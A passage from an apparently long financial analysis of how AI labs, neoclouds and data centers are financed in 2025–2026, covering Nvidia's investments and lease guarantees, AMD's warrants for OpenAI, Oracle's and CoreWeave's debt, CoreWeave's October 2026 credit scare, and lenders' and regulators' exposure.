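Nvidia buys $10 billion of new shares in the lab. Other investors take this as a good sign and buy another $10 billion. Lenders then provide $40 billion, because the shareholders would bear the first $20 billion of any loss. The lab pays Nvidia $40 billion for chips and related equipment, and spends the remaining $20 billion on the building and other suppliers. Nvidia reports $40 billion of revenue and records its $10 billion separately as an investment.

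Nvidia supplied a sixth of the lab's money, so if the lab drew on all its funding proportionally, Nvidia paid for a sixth of its own $40 billion sale, or $6.7 billion. If the lab spent all of Nvidia's money on Nvidia's products, the figure is $10 billion, or a quarter of the sale. Neither figure measures how much the investment added to Nvidia's sales. It added nothing if other investors would have supplied the $10 billion anyway, and the full $40 billion if no one else would have invested without Nvidia.

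Nvidia can afford to back a buyer that a bank would turn down. It keeps about 75% of its revenue after the direct cost of making its products, so filling the lab's order costs it roughly $10 billion. If the lab pays for the chips and then fails, and the lab's shares become worthless, Nvidia has spent $20 billion and taken in $40 billion. The lenders earn only interest and could lose much of what they lent.

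This reasoning is weaker during a shortage, because Nvidia could sell the same chips to someone else without investing anything. Nvidia says it can't make enough chips to meet demand, so its financing is probably meant to secure later sales more than current ones. On the August call, Bank of America analyst Vivek Arya pointed out that OpenAI and Anthropic are both developing their own chips. Huang replied that he was sure both would remain customers for a long time.

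Nvidia's equity investments could have paid for at most about 24% of its revenue in the six months to July. It spent $42.4 billion on shares in other companies in that period, and its revenue was $177.8 billion (Nvidia, 2026). The 24% figure assumes that all of that money came straight back as orders. The true share must be well below that, since some of these companies aren't customers, and labs spend their money over several years and on many other things. The estimate excludes sales that guarantees made possible.

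### Nvidia's deals with OpenAI and Anthropic

In September 2025 Nvidia announced a plan to invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI, which would deploy at least 10 gigawatts of Nvidia systems. Early in 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that Nvidia was rethinking the plan. Huang told reporters that the plan was "never a commitment" and suggested that Nvidia might join OpenAI's next funding round, according to Asianet Newsable. OpenAI announced that round in February, with $30 billion from Nvidia, less than a third of the original maximum.

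Nvidia agreed in November 2025 to invest up to $10 billion in Anthropic, which planned to start with one gigawatt of Nvidia capacity. Until then, Anthropic had relied mainly on Google's and Amazon's chips, so the deal brought Nvidia a customer that already had alternatives. By August 2026, Nvidia had invested nearly $50 billion in frontier labs.

Nvidia's largest promise to a lab is its August 2026 guarantee of up to $105 billion of the value of OpenAI's leases at a data-center campus in Pike County, Ohio. SB Energy, a company owned by the Japanese investor SoftBank, is developing the campus and will lease it to OpenAI for 20 years. The guaranteed leases cover the first 4.25 gigawatts, and Nvidia will be the site's exclusive chip supplier. Cyprus Mail's *Nvidia to provide up to $105 billion guarantee* (2026) reports Huang's estimate that this first phase could bring Nvidia as much as $200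 billion in revenue.

*Nvidia to invest $1.5B, provide up to $105B guarantee* (Avcioglu, 2026) explains the terms from Nvidia's filing. If OpenAI defaults, Nvidia generally pays the difference between a guaranteed minimum value for the lease and what SB Energy recovers by re-letting or selling the building. For example, if the minimum for one building were $20 billion and a new tenant's lease were worth $14 billion, Nvidia would owe $6 billion. Nvidia can also take over the lease. OpenAI must reimburse Nvidia for any payment, but a bankrupt OpenAI probably couldn't.

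The guarantee takes effect as each lease begins, starting in 2028, and can last 20 years. It gives Nvidia a stake in OpenAI's survival. If OpenAI stopped training new models but kept paying its rent, Nvidia would owe nothing, though it might sell fewer replacement chips. Nvidia would owe the most if OpenAI failed while every lab was cutting back, because new tenants would be hardest to find.

Nvidia's shares fell 5% after early reports that it might guarantee $250 billion. In *NVIDIA Backs OpenAI’s Gigantic 8GW Ohio AI Mega-Campus In Restructured Deal*, Lilly (2026) thinks investors' reaction probably explains why the guarantee was smaller. The two companies were reportedly also discussing how to finance OpenAI's chip purchases, which could total $350 billion over the life of the project.

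### CoreWeave and the other neoclouds

Nvidia is CoreWeave's main chip supplier and one of its shareholders. It invested another $2 billion in January 2026 and held about 12% of the company in November, according to International Business Times' *CoreWeave Stock Tumbles as Jensen Huang Exit Rattles Nvidia-Backed Neoclouds* (2026). At CoreWeave's market value of $31.4 billion, that stake was worth less than $4 billion.

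A promise Nvidia made in September 2025 may help CoreWeave more than the shares do. Until April 2032, Nvidia must buy cloud capacity that CoreWeave can't sell to other customers, under an order with an initial value of $6.3 billion. This promise, called a backstop, reassures CoreWeave's lenders because Nvidia would buy the unsold capacity if a lab left. The $6.3 billion equals about five days of Nvidia's current revenue, but it exceeds CoreWeave's revenue for the three months to September, which was $3.66 billion. Nvidia could therefore easily pay the full amount, but CoreWeave could still run short of money if it lost a large customer.

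Nvidia has since developed a more general version of the backstop. Lenders usually want a neocloud to sign a long-term tenant before they will finance a data center. Nvidia now promises to pay for part of the capacity if nobody else does, in exchange for a share of the neocloud's rental revenue above the amount it guarantees. Kress told investors that "we get paid twice", for the hardware and from the rent.

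By the end of October 2026 Nvidia had $540 billion of outstanding commitments. The table groups them using Tom's Hardware's figures.

| Nvidia's commitment | Amount, $ billion | When Nvidia must pay |
|---|---|---|
| Parts and manufacturing capacity | 390 | As its own suppliers deliver |
| Ohio lease guarantee | up to 105 | If OpenAI defaults and a new tenant or buyer doesn't cover the guaranteed value |
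| Agreements with neoclouds | 32 | If rental revenue falls short of the guaranteed minimum |
| Other guarantees | up to 13 | Mostly if a partner defaults |

Promises to customers make up little more than a quarter of the total. Nvidia owes the rest to memory makers, chip factories and other suppliers, with $203 billion due in the next fiscal year. At the profit margins Nvidia expects, that amount is roughly the cost of producing its forecast $740 billion of sales. Nvidia has already committed to buying most of what its forecast growth requires. If orders stopped growing, it would have to cancel, postpone or store parts worth many billions, even if no lab defaulted.

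Nvidia also owned $93.9 billion of shares in other companies in July, including some that aren't customers. Gains on shares made up $23.7 billion of its pre-tax profit in the previous six months, about a sixth of the total. So Nvidia's profit, like Amazon's, depends partly on the labs' valuations.

### AMD's warrants for OpenAI

AMD has reversed the usual direction of vendor financing by offering its own shares to a customer. In October 2025 OpenAI agreed to deploy up to 6 gigawatts of AMD chips, and AMD issued it a warrant to buy up to 160 million AMD shares, about a tenth of the company, at one cent each.

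OpenAI can't use the warrant until the shares "vest", or become available to it. According to AMD's October 2025 filing, the first batch vests with the first gigawatt, and later batches vest as purchases rise to 6 gigawatts. AMD's share price must also reach a series of targets, ending at $600, and OpenAI must meet technical and commercial conditions. The warrant expires in October 2030.

The shares work like a discount that AMD's other shareholders pay for. If all 160 million vested at $600, they would be worth $96 billion, or $16 billion for each gigawatt deployed. AMD pays no cash, but its existing shareholders would own a smaller part of the company. They gain only if OpenAI's orders, and any customers who follow OpenAI's example, add more to AMD's value than the shares are worth.

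AMD's deal also gives OpenAI a reason to keep scaling. A lab that has taken Nvidia's money can slow down and keep the money, but if OpenAI stopped at 2 gigawatts of AMD chips, it would not receive the shares tied to the remaining four. An industry-wide slowdown could also reduce the number of shares OpenAI receives, since it might keep AMD's share price below the deal's targets.

The companies planned to begin with one gigawatt in the second half of 2026. On that schedule, at most the first batch of shares could have vested by December. AMD is still a secondary supplier. Sachin Katti, who runs OpenAI's computing infrastructure, wrote in early 2026 that Nvidia was the "core" of OpenAI's systems and listed AMD among the partners OpenAI was adding around it.

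### Is the demand real?

Critics call these deals circular because money leaves the chipmaker as an investment and returns as revenue. They argue that sales that depend on the seller's money are weak evidence of what AI is worth to its users. Thurrott's *Nvidia Revenues Jump 106 Percent to $96.2 Billion* reports that Morgan Stanley described Nvidia's business as "balance sheet-as-a-service", because a few large buyers account for so much of its revenue and Nvidia funds some of them.

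Tunguz (2026), a venture investor, adds that Nvidia is giving its customers more time to pay. They took an average of 60 days in the July quarter, up from 45, and owed Nvidia $63 billion at quarter's end. Tunguz thinks this helps the labs and neoclouds. Kress attributed it to large purchases by "investment-grade" customers, which have good credit ratings. If she is right, the longer terms mostly benefit companies that could easily pay sooner, so they are weak evidence that Nvidia is propping up demand.

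Huang denies that the Ohio deal is circular, and Kress argues that Nvidia's support is small relative to its cash flow and that other customers could use the chips if a lab dropped out. Nvidia also says customers want more than it can supply. Morningstar's *Nvidia earns upgrade as AI buildouts accelerate* cites high rental prices for AI chips as a sign of shortage. Rental prices are better evidence than Nvidia's sales, because a glut of subsidized chips would push rental prices down. But the labs are among the largest renters and pay partly with investors' money, so rental prices could be high even if the labs' own customers aren't covering the cost.

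The demand can be real and still depend on Nvidia's support. Kress conceded that the labs "are growing faster than what their balance sheets and credit profiles can support". Without Nvidia's guarantees, they would presumably build some of this capacity later, at higher interest rates, or not at all. To shift more of the funding to others, Nvidia has announced plans with six investment firms, including BlackRock and Goldman Sachs, to raise more than $500 billion from outside investors, though the parties had not yet signed definitive agreements. Outside money would make the financing less circular, but it wouldn't show that the labs can repay it.

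The most direct test is whether the labs' customers pay enough to cover the labs' computing bills. Anthropic's customers do for now, since its compute cost about 55% of its revenue in the first half of 2026, but its contracted payments are due to rise steeply. OpenAI's position looks weaker. Its annualized revenue was reportedly $50 billion at the end of November, and it had expected nearly 20% more (Deutscher, 2026, *Nvidia, OpenAI earnings revelations send tech stocks lower*). In the September quarter, OpenAI was paying Microsoft alone at a rate of $40 billion a year, including Microsoft's share of OpenAI's revenue. That leaves little for OpenAI's other suppliers and its staff, so investors are almost certainly paying for part of its growth. They may be becoming more cautious, since OpenAI has reportedly cut the target for its current funding round from $30 billion to $20 billion.

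If labs and neoclouds can finance new chips on similar terms without Nvidia's backing, the charge of circularity will be much weaker. But if lenders keep demanding guarantees even as the labs' revenue grows, critics will have a stronger case that Nvidia's sales depend on its credit. Under the Ohio contract, Nvidia's guarantee can end early if OpenAI earns a satisfactory credit rating of its own, which would be one sign that OpenAI can borrow without Nvidia's help.

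## Oracle and CoreWeave as companies that borrowed to build for the labs

Oracle and CoreWeave have borrowed heavily to buy Nvidia's chips years before rent from customers covers the cost, and both rely on a few very large customers. Microsoft, Amazon and Google also build before customers pay, but if a lab left, they could fall back on large profits from office software, retail or advertising. Oracle has smaller profits from its older software business to fall back on, and CoreWeave does little except rent out computing power.

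The table uses Oracle's latest results, from September, and CoreWeave's, from November (CoreWeave, 2026). The debt totals come from Primary Ignition's *Oracle Cloud Revenue Growth Hits 30% as $664B Backlog Mounts* (2026) and Gulf News' *CoreWeave Q3 revenue surges 168%, raises 2026 forecast* (2026).

| | Oracle, quarter to 31 August 2026 | CoreWeave, quarter to 30 September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $19.3 billion | $3.7 billion |
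| Operating income | $6.7 billion | $0.2 billion |
| Backlog | $664 billion | $132.5 billion |
| Debt | $125 billion | about $47 billion |
| Planned capital expenditure | $90–95 billion (year to May 2027) | $37–39 billion (2026) |

At these rates Oracle owes about a year and a half of revenue and CoreWeave more than three years of it.

### Oracle's contract with OpenAI

Oracle made its name selling database software. Its backlog grew from $138 billion in May 2025 to $455 billion three months later, which Oracle (2025) attributed to four contracts with three unnamed customers. The Wall Street Journal then reported that OpenAI had agreed to buy $300 billion of computing power from Oracle over roughly five years, a deal that would provide most of the new revenue. Within days, the credit rating agency Moody's warned of several risks in the contracts, according to Cyprus Mail's *Oracle's AI deals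 bring revenue potential but raise credit concerns* (2025).

A $300 billion contract over five years averages $60 billion a year, more than OpenAI's reported revenue of about $50 billion a year. OpenAI can therefore honour the contract only if its revenue grows a great deal or it keeps finding investors.

Oracle based its growth plan on these contracts. It forecast that revenue from renting out computing infrastructure would rise from $18 billion in the year ending May 2026 to $144 billion four years later, and said that most of the total was already under contract. It met the first year's target almost exactly, but revenue must still grow about eightfold in four years to meet the last.

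Oracle's backlog of contracted future sales kept growing, to $523 billion in November 2025, helped by commitments from Meta and Nvidia, then to $553 billion in February 2026 and $638 billion in May. In spring 2026 press reports put OpenAI's share at 54%, which matches $300 billion of the February total. S&P Global Ratings put it at roughly half of the May total, or about $319 billion. Oracle has been adding other customers, but if that amount hasn't changed, OpenAI still accounts for about 48% of the latest backlog.

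OpenAI has so far mattered much less to Oracle's sales. No customer accounted for 10% or more of revenue in the year to May 2026, according to Medici List's *ORACLE CORP*, an AI-assisted summary of the annual report. OpenAI therefore paid Oracle less than $6.7 billion that year, which is about a ninth of the contract's yearly average.

### When the backlog falls due

Oracle expected 12% of its May backlog to become revenue within twelve months and another 34% in the two years after that, the Miami Herald reports. Those shares come to $77 billion and $217 billion, or about $294 billion over three years, which leaves roughly $344 billion for later.

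By September the schedule had moved forward a little. Oracle's finance chief, Hilary Maxson, told analysts that about half of the backlog would become revenue within 36 months (Asianet Newsable's *ORCL Stock Soars 7% After-Hours*). That is about $332 billion of the $664 billion backlog.

Because of the delay, how much a slowdown would hurt Oracle depends on when it happens. If OpenAI ran out of money in 2027, Oracle would lose a large future customer, but it would not yet have built much of the promised capacity and could cancel some of the work. If that happened in 2029, Oracle would have built most of the capacity and would still be waiting for a large part of the payment.

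### Cash, debt and leases

In the year to May 2026, Oracle's operations brought in a record $32.0 billion of cash. Oracle's capital expenditure was $55.7 billion, so its free cash flow was minus $23.7 billion, compared with minus $0.4 billion a year earlier. It covered the gap by issuing $43 billion of bonds, some not due until 2066, and $5 billion of preferred shares that will convert into ordinary shares.

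Oracle's free cash flow was negative again in the next quarter, by about $5 billion, although customer prepayments helped lift operating cash flow to $23 billion. Oracle also sold $20 billion of new shares, raising cash without adding debt.

In July S&P cut Oracle's credit rating to BBB-, one step above "speculative grade", the category for riskier borrowers. PPC Land's *S&P cuts Oracle to BBB- as AI buildout widens cash deficit* (2026) summarises S&P's reasoning. S&P had expected Oracle's capital expenditure to be $60 billion in the year to May 2027, but Oracle plans to spend $90 billion to $95 billion. S&P now forecasts a cash deficit of nearly $42 billion that year and a return to positive cash flow by 2029. S&P thinks Oracle would do worse in a downturn than the larger cloud companies, because Oracle has fewer uses of its own for the computing power and less money to get through it.

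Oracle's debt figure leaves out most of its lease commitments. The company rents many of its data centers from developers, and as of February 2026 it had signed $261 billion of leases, with terms of 15 to 19 years, that had not yet started and so did not appear on its balance sheet. Spread evenly over 17 years, these leases would cost about $15 billion a year, compared with operating income of $20.6 billion in Oracle's last full year.

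These leases last about three times as long as the reported OpenAI contract. If half of them, by value, are for OpenAI's sites and OpenAI leaves after five years, Oracle would still owe about $92 billion in rent over the following twelve years. New tenants might cover all of that rent or only part of it. Oracle's *Annual Report 10-K* (2026) warns investors of this mismatch and adds that some of its large customers may themselves be heavily in debt.

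Oracle's best evidence that it could find new tenants comes from its older chips. Co-chief executive Clay Magouyrk said on a call in September that Oracle had rented out again every AI chip whose contract ended that quarter, at a price 20% higher than before, and that most of these chips were at least four years old. Wallstreetcn's Chinese account of the call also gives a utilisation rate of 97.9%. Those figures make it less likely that chips become worthless after a few years, as many had feared. But Oracle achieved them during a shortage that the labs helped to cause, so they are weak evidence that it could re-let whole campuses if OpenAI gave them up.

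### When the customer pays for the chips

Since early 2026 Oracle has reduced its risk by getting customers to pay for the chips in its data centers. Oracle (2026) says these customers either pay in advance so that Oracle can buy the chips, or buy the chips themselves and give them to Oracle to install and run.

Huang estimates that one gigawatt costs $60 billion, of which $40 billion goes to Nvidia. Under an ordinary contract for that capacity, Oracle has to borrow the $40 billion for chips before the lab has paid much rent. If the lab fails a year later, Oracle still owes that money and must find someone else to rent the chips, perhaps at a lower price. If the lab has paid for the chips, Oracle never borrows the $40 billion. The lab and its investors bear the loss on the chips, and Oracle is left with the building and the power supply. The lab also has a stronger reason to stay, since leaving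 would no longer save it the cost of the chips.

By May 2026, Oracle's large AI contracts included $75 billion of hardware that customers prepay for or supply themselves. Oracle added $114 billion to its backlog between December and May, mostly from contracts of this kind. It signed another $30 billion of AI contracts in the following quarter and said they would not increase the amount it needed to raise. Wallstreetcn reports that Oracle expects its own cash spending for the year to be at most $70 billion, with gross capital expenditure of $90 billion or more.

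Most of the backlog doesn't have this protection, however. S&P treats the prepayments as a feature of recent contracts, so Oracle probably still has to buy much of the equipment for the original OpenAI deal. A prepayment for chips also doesn't shorten a 15-year lease. If OpenAI borrows to pay for its chips in advance, the risk moves from Oracle's lenders to OpenAI's, but a slowdown that cut off OpenAI's funding would still stop the project.

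### How CoreWeave borrows against a contract

CoreWeave started in 2017 and mined bitcoin before it turned to AI. It now funds most of its business with loans secured by its customers' contracts. It signs a customer to a multiyear contract, then takes the contract to lenders, who agree to provide money as the work proceeds (a "delayed-draw" loan). CoreWeave uses the money to buy and install the chips, and repays the loan out of the customer's payments. Sean Cray of Moody's told Reuters that CoreWeave does not buy chips speculatively, which means it normally has a customer before it orders them.

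In an invented example, a lab agrees to pay CoreWeave $3 billion a year for five years. The equipment costs $10 billion, and CoreWeave borrows $8 billion of that at 9% interest. Repaying the loan in equal yearly amounts costs about $2.1 billion a year, and power, rent and staff cost another $0.6 billion, which leaves CoreWeave about $0.3 billion a year. By the end of the contract, it has recovered most of the $2 billion it put in itself and repaid the loan, so its profit depends on how much it can earn by renting out the five-year-old chips again.

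If the lab stops paying after two years, CoreWeave still owes $5.2 billion. A new tenant paying the same price would solve the problem, but if the price were more than about a tenth lower, the rent would not cover the loan and the running costs, and CoreWeave would have to make up the difference from other income. A large cloud company could easily do that for one contract, but CoreWeave has little other income, and its other customers might be leaving for the same reason.

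CoreWeave's accounts show that it has little financial slack. In the September quarter it earned $2.26 billion before interest, depreciation and some other costs. Interest took $846 million, nearly a quarter of revenue, and left about $1.4 billion. Planned capital expenditure for 2026 averages more than $9 billion a quarter, so lenders, shareholders and customers have to provide most of the money. The company lost $709 million in the September quarter and expects to pay $1.05 billion to $1.15 billion in interest in the next one. Its debt rose by $11.8 billion in three months, according to Freedom Bunker's *CoreWeave Pops On Beat And Raise* (2026).

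The investor Jim Chanos, who bets on falling share prices, argues that CoreWeave earns a pre-tax return of only 2% to 3% on the money invested in it (International Business Times Australia's *CoreWeave Stock Soars Nearly 20% After Blowout Third Quarter* (2026)). The published figures are consistent with that. Adjusted operating income of $379 million a quarter, or about $1.5 billion a year, is roughly 3% of the company's debt alone, while interest is about 7% of that debt. The comparison is somewhat unfair, because part of the debt paid for data centers that haven't opened yet. CoreWeave expects the gap between operating income and interest to close as those data centers open, and forecasts an adjusted profit in the first half of 2028.

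CoreWeave's customers include OpenAI and Meta. OpenAI bought more capacity in the September quarter, as did smaller AI companies such as Cohere and Perplexity. CoreWeave says that nine of the ten leading developers of large models use its services. Having many customers reduces the harm to CoreWeave if one lab fails, but it protects the company little against a slowdown that affects all of them. The results announcement doesn't break down the $132.5 billion backlog by customer, so it doesn't show OpenAI's share.

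### The credit scare of October 2026

In mid-October investors began to doubt that CoreWeave could keep borrowing. The large cloud companies had hinted at construction delays and slower growth in capital spending, and some of CoreWeave's rivals were struggling to sell shares or borrow. On Wednesday 14 October CoreWeave's shares fell by about 15%. By the end of the week the yield on its bonds due in 2030 had risen five percentage points, to about 16%.

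A bond's yield is the annual return a buyer gets at the current price, and it rises when the price falls. A bond that pays 9.75% interest and has five years left would have to sell for about 82 cents on the dollar to yield 15%. These bonds are unsecured, so if CoreWeave failed, the lenders who hold its contracts and chips as security would have first claim on those assets.

The price of insuring CoreWeave's debt rose as well. Press reports put the yearly price of a credit default swap, which insures against a borrower's default, near 1,000 basis points, or 10% of the insured amount. They said this implied a nearly 63% chance that CoreWeave would default within five years.

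To get that number, start with what the insurer would have to pay. If the bondholders recovered half of their money after a default, the insurer would owe the other half. It would then break even when the yearly default risk multiplied by 0.5 equalled the 10% premium:

yearly default risk = 10% ÷ 0.5 = 20%

Five years at 20% don't add up to certainty, because each year's risk applies only if the company has survived until then. With a constant risk, the chance of surviving five years is e to the power of minus (0.2 × 5), or e⁻¹, which is about 37%. The chance of default is the rest:

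1 − e⁻¹ ≈ 63%

The result depends on the assumed recovery. At the 40% recovery that traders commonly assume, the same premium implies about 57%. Reuters reported a higher premium that week, about 1,200 basis points, which also gives 63% at a 40% recovery.

This 63% is derived from the price of default insurance, which covers more than expected losses. Sellers also charge for bearing risk, and they can charge more when many bondholders want protection at once. If half of the 10% premium were payment for bearing risk, the implied yearly default risk would fall to 10% and the five-year figure to 39%. Nobody outside the market can say exactly how much of the premium is payment for bearing risk.

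Saurav Sen of the research firm Gimme Credit told Reuters that the selloff "risks becoming a self-fulfilling prophecy". CoreWeave earns the revenue in its backlog only after it builds the capacity, and it has to borrow to build. If lenders demand 16%, some contracts that were profitable at 9% no longer are, and CoreWeave could fail to deliver capacity that customers still want. In a slowdown, a neocloud could therefore get into trouble before any lab missed a payment, because lenders expected trouble. Nvidia's promise to buy CoreWeave's unsold capacity doesn't help much here, since it addresses weak demand and not the cost of credit.

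### Intrator's reply and the November results

On the day the shares fell, CoreWeave's chief executive, Michael Intrator, told employees in a memo that markets can "misunderstand and act irrationally" and that the company's backlog was more than enough to support its debt (The Standard). The backlog had been $104.2 billion in June, and CoreWeave had since added more than $25 billion of commitments. Its debt was about $50 billion at most.

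The backlog is nearly three times the debt, but CoreWeave can't use all of it to repay lenders. At its current margin before interest and depreciation, 62%, the $132.5 billion would leave about $82 billion after running costs. Repaying the existing debt would reduce that to $35 billion, which would have to cover all future interest and the equipment CoreWeave still has to buy to fulfil the contracts. It plans to spend more than that in 2026 alone. Intrator's claim holds for the debt CoreWeave has now, provided that the customers pay, but not necessarily for the debt it would need to take on to finish building.

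Like Oracle, CoreWeave is asking customers to cover more of the cost of building. When it reported results on 10 November, it expected about $9 billion in customer prepayments and deposits within three months, and said such payments, along with help from hardware partners such as Nvidia, should fund most of its spending in 2027. Its finance chief, Nitin Agrawal, ruled out more unsecured borrowing by the parent company through 2027 at current yields. CoreWeave had also raised its prices by 25% in July and by another 10% later that quarter, which would be hard to do if customers were leaving.

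The shares rose nearly 20% the next day, but they had lost about 42% in the month before, and they fell again a few days later when Huang resigned from Nvidia. Bond investors were still worried just before the results. According to Freedom Bunker, CoreWeave's bonds due in 2031 yielded more than 15% at that point, and insurance against default cost more than 1,100 basis points.

Investors had also worried before the results that Democratic gains in the November elections would slow data center construction. Brett Knoblauch, an analyst at Cantor Fitzgerald, argued that CoreWeave might benefit, because a shortage of new capacity would make its existing capacity more valuable (Asianet Newsable's *CRWV Stock Climbs 8% After-Hours* (2026)). That is plausible for the 1.7 gigawatts CoreWeave already runs. But it has contracted for more than 4.6 gigawatts, so most of its planned growth depends on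 sites that have not yet opened. Intrator says that nearly all of its power is already online or has permits. If he is right, a halt to new permits would hurt CoreWeave less than its competitors, while a fall in the labs' demand would hurt it more than almost any other large supplier.

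## Lenders and electric utilities

A lender may wait more than twenty years to be fully repaid for a data center, and a utility may take thirty or forty to recover the cost of a power plant. The customers they rely on have usually signed much shorter contracts, often for four to fifteen years. Neither gains much on an existing investment if AI does better than expected, because a bond pays fixed interest and a regulator limits what a utility earns on each plant. Their interests in scaling can still differ, because a utility earns more when it builds more, while an existing holder of a data-center bond may be better off if the borrower stops adding debt.

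### Who holds the debt

Banks typically lend for construction and then try to pass part of the loan or its risk to others. Private credit funds lend money raised from investors, without going through banks or public bond markets. Insurers and pension funds buy bonds directly and also invest in private credit funds, so a pension plan can lend to the same data center in two ways.

Stefan Hepp, who teaches at the University of Chicago's business school, breaks down the total in the school's *How Worried Should We Be About AI Debt?*. Like the Bank of England, he counts Meta and Oracle among the big technology companies, along with Alphabet, Amazon and Microsoft.

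| Kind of debt | Amount, $ billion | What repays it |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary bonds of the five companies | 520 | The companies' profits from all their businesses |
| Loans for particular data centers and projects | 250 | Mostly rent from the tenants |
| Private credit | 200 | Varies by loan |
| Infrastructure and asset-backed securities | 60 | Mostly rent, bundled into bonds |
| Loans to computing companies, with chips and other assets as collateral | 35 | Customers' payments for computing |
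| Total | 1,065 | |

The $1.1 trillion total is approximate. The private-credit figure is Hepp's own estimate, and he leaves out suppliers' guarantees, which he thinks nobody can measure reliably. He also leaves out about $675 billion of leases the five companies had signed but that hadn't yet begun.

The Bank of England gives a much larger figure, more than $4 trillion, according to Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026). It combines the big technology companies' debts with their off-balance-sheet commitments, so it is closer to what the companies may eventually have to pay than to what lenders have at risk now. But the lenders' share is growing quickly. The Bank expects the companies to issue more than $305 billion of AI-related bonds in 2026, over twice the 2025 amount.

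Banks limit how much they lend to any one industry, and some have reached those limits. The Decoder's *Building AI data centers is becoming a stress test for banks* describes a $38 billion loan package for Oracle-linked sites in Texas and Wisconsin, which JPMorgan and the Japanese bank MUFG spent months trying to spread among other lenders. Banks also pay insurers to share the risk. According to Korea JoongAng Daily's *AI bubble fears push lenders that bankrolled boom to pull back*, a bank typically transfers 20% to 50% of a loan's risk and gives up 50% to 70% of what it expects to earn on that portion. If a bank expects to earn $10 million a year on a loan and insures 40% of it, the insurance costs $2 million to $2.8 million a year.

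According to Hepp, banks mostly hold claims that borrowers must repay first. Private credit funds and other specialised funds would take the first losses and pass them on to their investors, mainly pension plans, endowments, and insurers owned by private equity firms. Many of these investors have no direct relationship with an AI lab and may not know how much they depend on one.

### Hyperion, piece by piece

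Meta's Hyperion campus in Louisiana shows how a data-center deal can divide these risks. Meta, which trains its own AI models, will be the only tenant. Fortune's *Meta's $27 billion bet turns AI compute into Wall Street's hottest new* (2025) reports that funds managed by Blue Owl Capital, a private-credit firm, own 80% of the venture behind the campus and Meta owns 20%.

The campus will cost about $27 billion to develop. Beignet Investor sold $27.3 billion of bonds due in 2049 to pay for it. The buyers included the bond manager PIMCO and BlackRock, which bought more than $3 billion. Because the bonds cover roughly the whole development budget, the owners have little money at stake to absorb losses before the bondholders do, so the bondholders depend heavily on Meta's promises.

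Meta's leases begin in 2029. Its rent will pay the bondholders 6.58% interest and gradually repay their principal. The first leases last only four years, whereas leases on such large sites usually last at least ten, according to Bisnow. Meta can extend its leases four times, to a total of twenty years. In exchange for this flexibility, Meta has promised the venture a capped payment if it leaves within the first sixteen years and the campus is worth less than a guaranteed value. Perera (2026), in *THE CLOCKS ON ONE BUILDING*, puts that value at about $28 billion initially, declining over time.

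Suppose Meta leaves in 2033, when the guaranteed value has fallen to $26 billion, and the campus sells for $15 billion. If the contract's other conditions are met and the payment is within the cap, Meta owes the $11 billion difference. If the bondholders are still owed $24 billion, they are repaid in full, and the owners divide the remaining $2 billion. Meta bears most of the loss, and the owners lose the rent they had hoped for. The bondholders lose money only if Meta can't pay or the cap leaves a shortfall. The rating agency S&P concluded that the guarantee would be enough to repay them in most plausible cases.

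The guarantee ends four years before the bonds mature, but this may matter little. If Meta renews its lease for the last time in 2045, it will pay rent until the bonds mature. If it leaves in 2045 instead, the guarantee should still apply.

Meta also carries much of the construction risk. According to findvalue23, in *Study*, it owes full rent even if construction is late, though it receives credits in return, and it covers costs above 105% of the budget. The bonds cost Meta about 1.1 percentage points more than its own long-term bonds, or roughly $310 million extra in the first full year. Meta pays this premium to keep the debt off its balance sheet and to be able to leave early, so it has already paid for some freedom to slow down, on terms its lenders accepted.

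In July 2026 Meta used the same structure for a campus in El Paso, Texas, this time with BlackRock funds as the main owner. Borrowing had become more expensive. IBTimes UK's *Meta Pays 7.5% on $12.5 Billion Data Centre Debt* reports a yield of about 7.5%, and The Business Times' *BlackRock raises US$12.5 billion of debt for Meta data centre* reports that investors ordered only 1.6 times the amount of bonds on offer.

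At the sites Oracle leases for OpenAI, the developer that owns the building borrows money to construct it. Because Oracle owes the rent even if OpenAI leaves, the developer's lenders lose money only if Oracle fails or has a right to end the lease.

In Anthropic's Big Sky deal, Broadcom's guarantee protects the senior lenders, while junior lenders rely on the resale value of the chips. Hepp points out that the guarantee would be weakest just when lenders needed it, because whatever stopped Anthropic from paying might also reduce orders for Broadcom's chips. If several labs failed together, used chips would also flood the market.

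### Why lenders might accept less building

By autumn 2026 lenders were already becoming more selective. More than 30 bankers, investors and others spoke to Bloomberg for *Wall Street’s AI Debt Machine Is Starting to Choke on Supply*, and all said that raising money had become much harder within months. Yields on the highest-rated data-center bonds had risen from below 5% at the start of the year to nearly 7%. At least 18 riskier financings yielded 10% or more, as did CoreWeave's bonds.

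Investors were especially worried about tenants' rights to cancel. Oracle had sent a notice seeking to defer payments if a data center in New Mexico opened late. One hedge fund rejected a deal because the customer could cancel after a three-month delay, and lawyers described other contracts that set the limit at 180 days. Under such contracts, a government that merely delayed construction could leave lenders with a half-finished building and no tenant. Hyperion's lenders don't face this risk, because Meta owes rent even if construction is delayed.

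But existing lenders could benefit if companies built less, because new bonds with higher yields push down the price of old ones. John Yovanovic of MetLife Investment Management complained to Bloomberg that borrowers "do not care" about "marking down paper you've bought". Hyperion's bonds had fallen to about 96 cents on the dollar by July.

Slower progress could also protect the lenders' collateral. In July the Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) warned that data centers could become outdated if they could not support the latest chips, while much of the debt on them lasts more than ten years. If chips improved more slowly, older buildings and chips would keep their value longer. A lender could therefore benefit from a slowdown if the data center's tenant kept paying.

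That benefit disappears if the slowdown cuts the tenant's income or prevents refinancing. Project loans are particularly exposed because they often fall due long before the building has earned back its cost. The banks and fund managers who arrange loans also have different interests from those who hold the debt. They earn fees on new deals, so they would lose business in a slowdown even if every existing loan were repaid.

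### What financial authorities said in 2026

In April the International Monetary Fund (IMF) thought a pullback in AI investment would have only a modest overall effect on financial stability, according to The New Arab's *IMF warns Middle East war driving financial stability risks*. By October it was more concerned, warning that "the consequences of an AI correction could be global", as quoted in The Business Times' *IMF cites AI slowdown, spiking yields as looming global market risks*.

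The IMF is worried in part about circular deals. *Global Financial Markets Face Rising Risks From AI, Bond Yields, and Cyberattacks* (Vamvakidis and Wu, 2026) describes a review of 14 such deals made since 2023. These involved about $300 billion of equity and $650 billion of debt, in exchange for $1.4 trillion of promised future revenue. If a company that received the money got into trouble, the expected revenue and the value of the investments would both fall, which would make the debt riskier. Vamvakidis and Wu want regulators to limit how much banks can lend to AI and private credit, and to make banks hold more capital against those loans.

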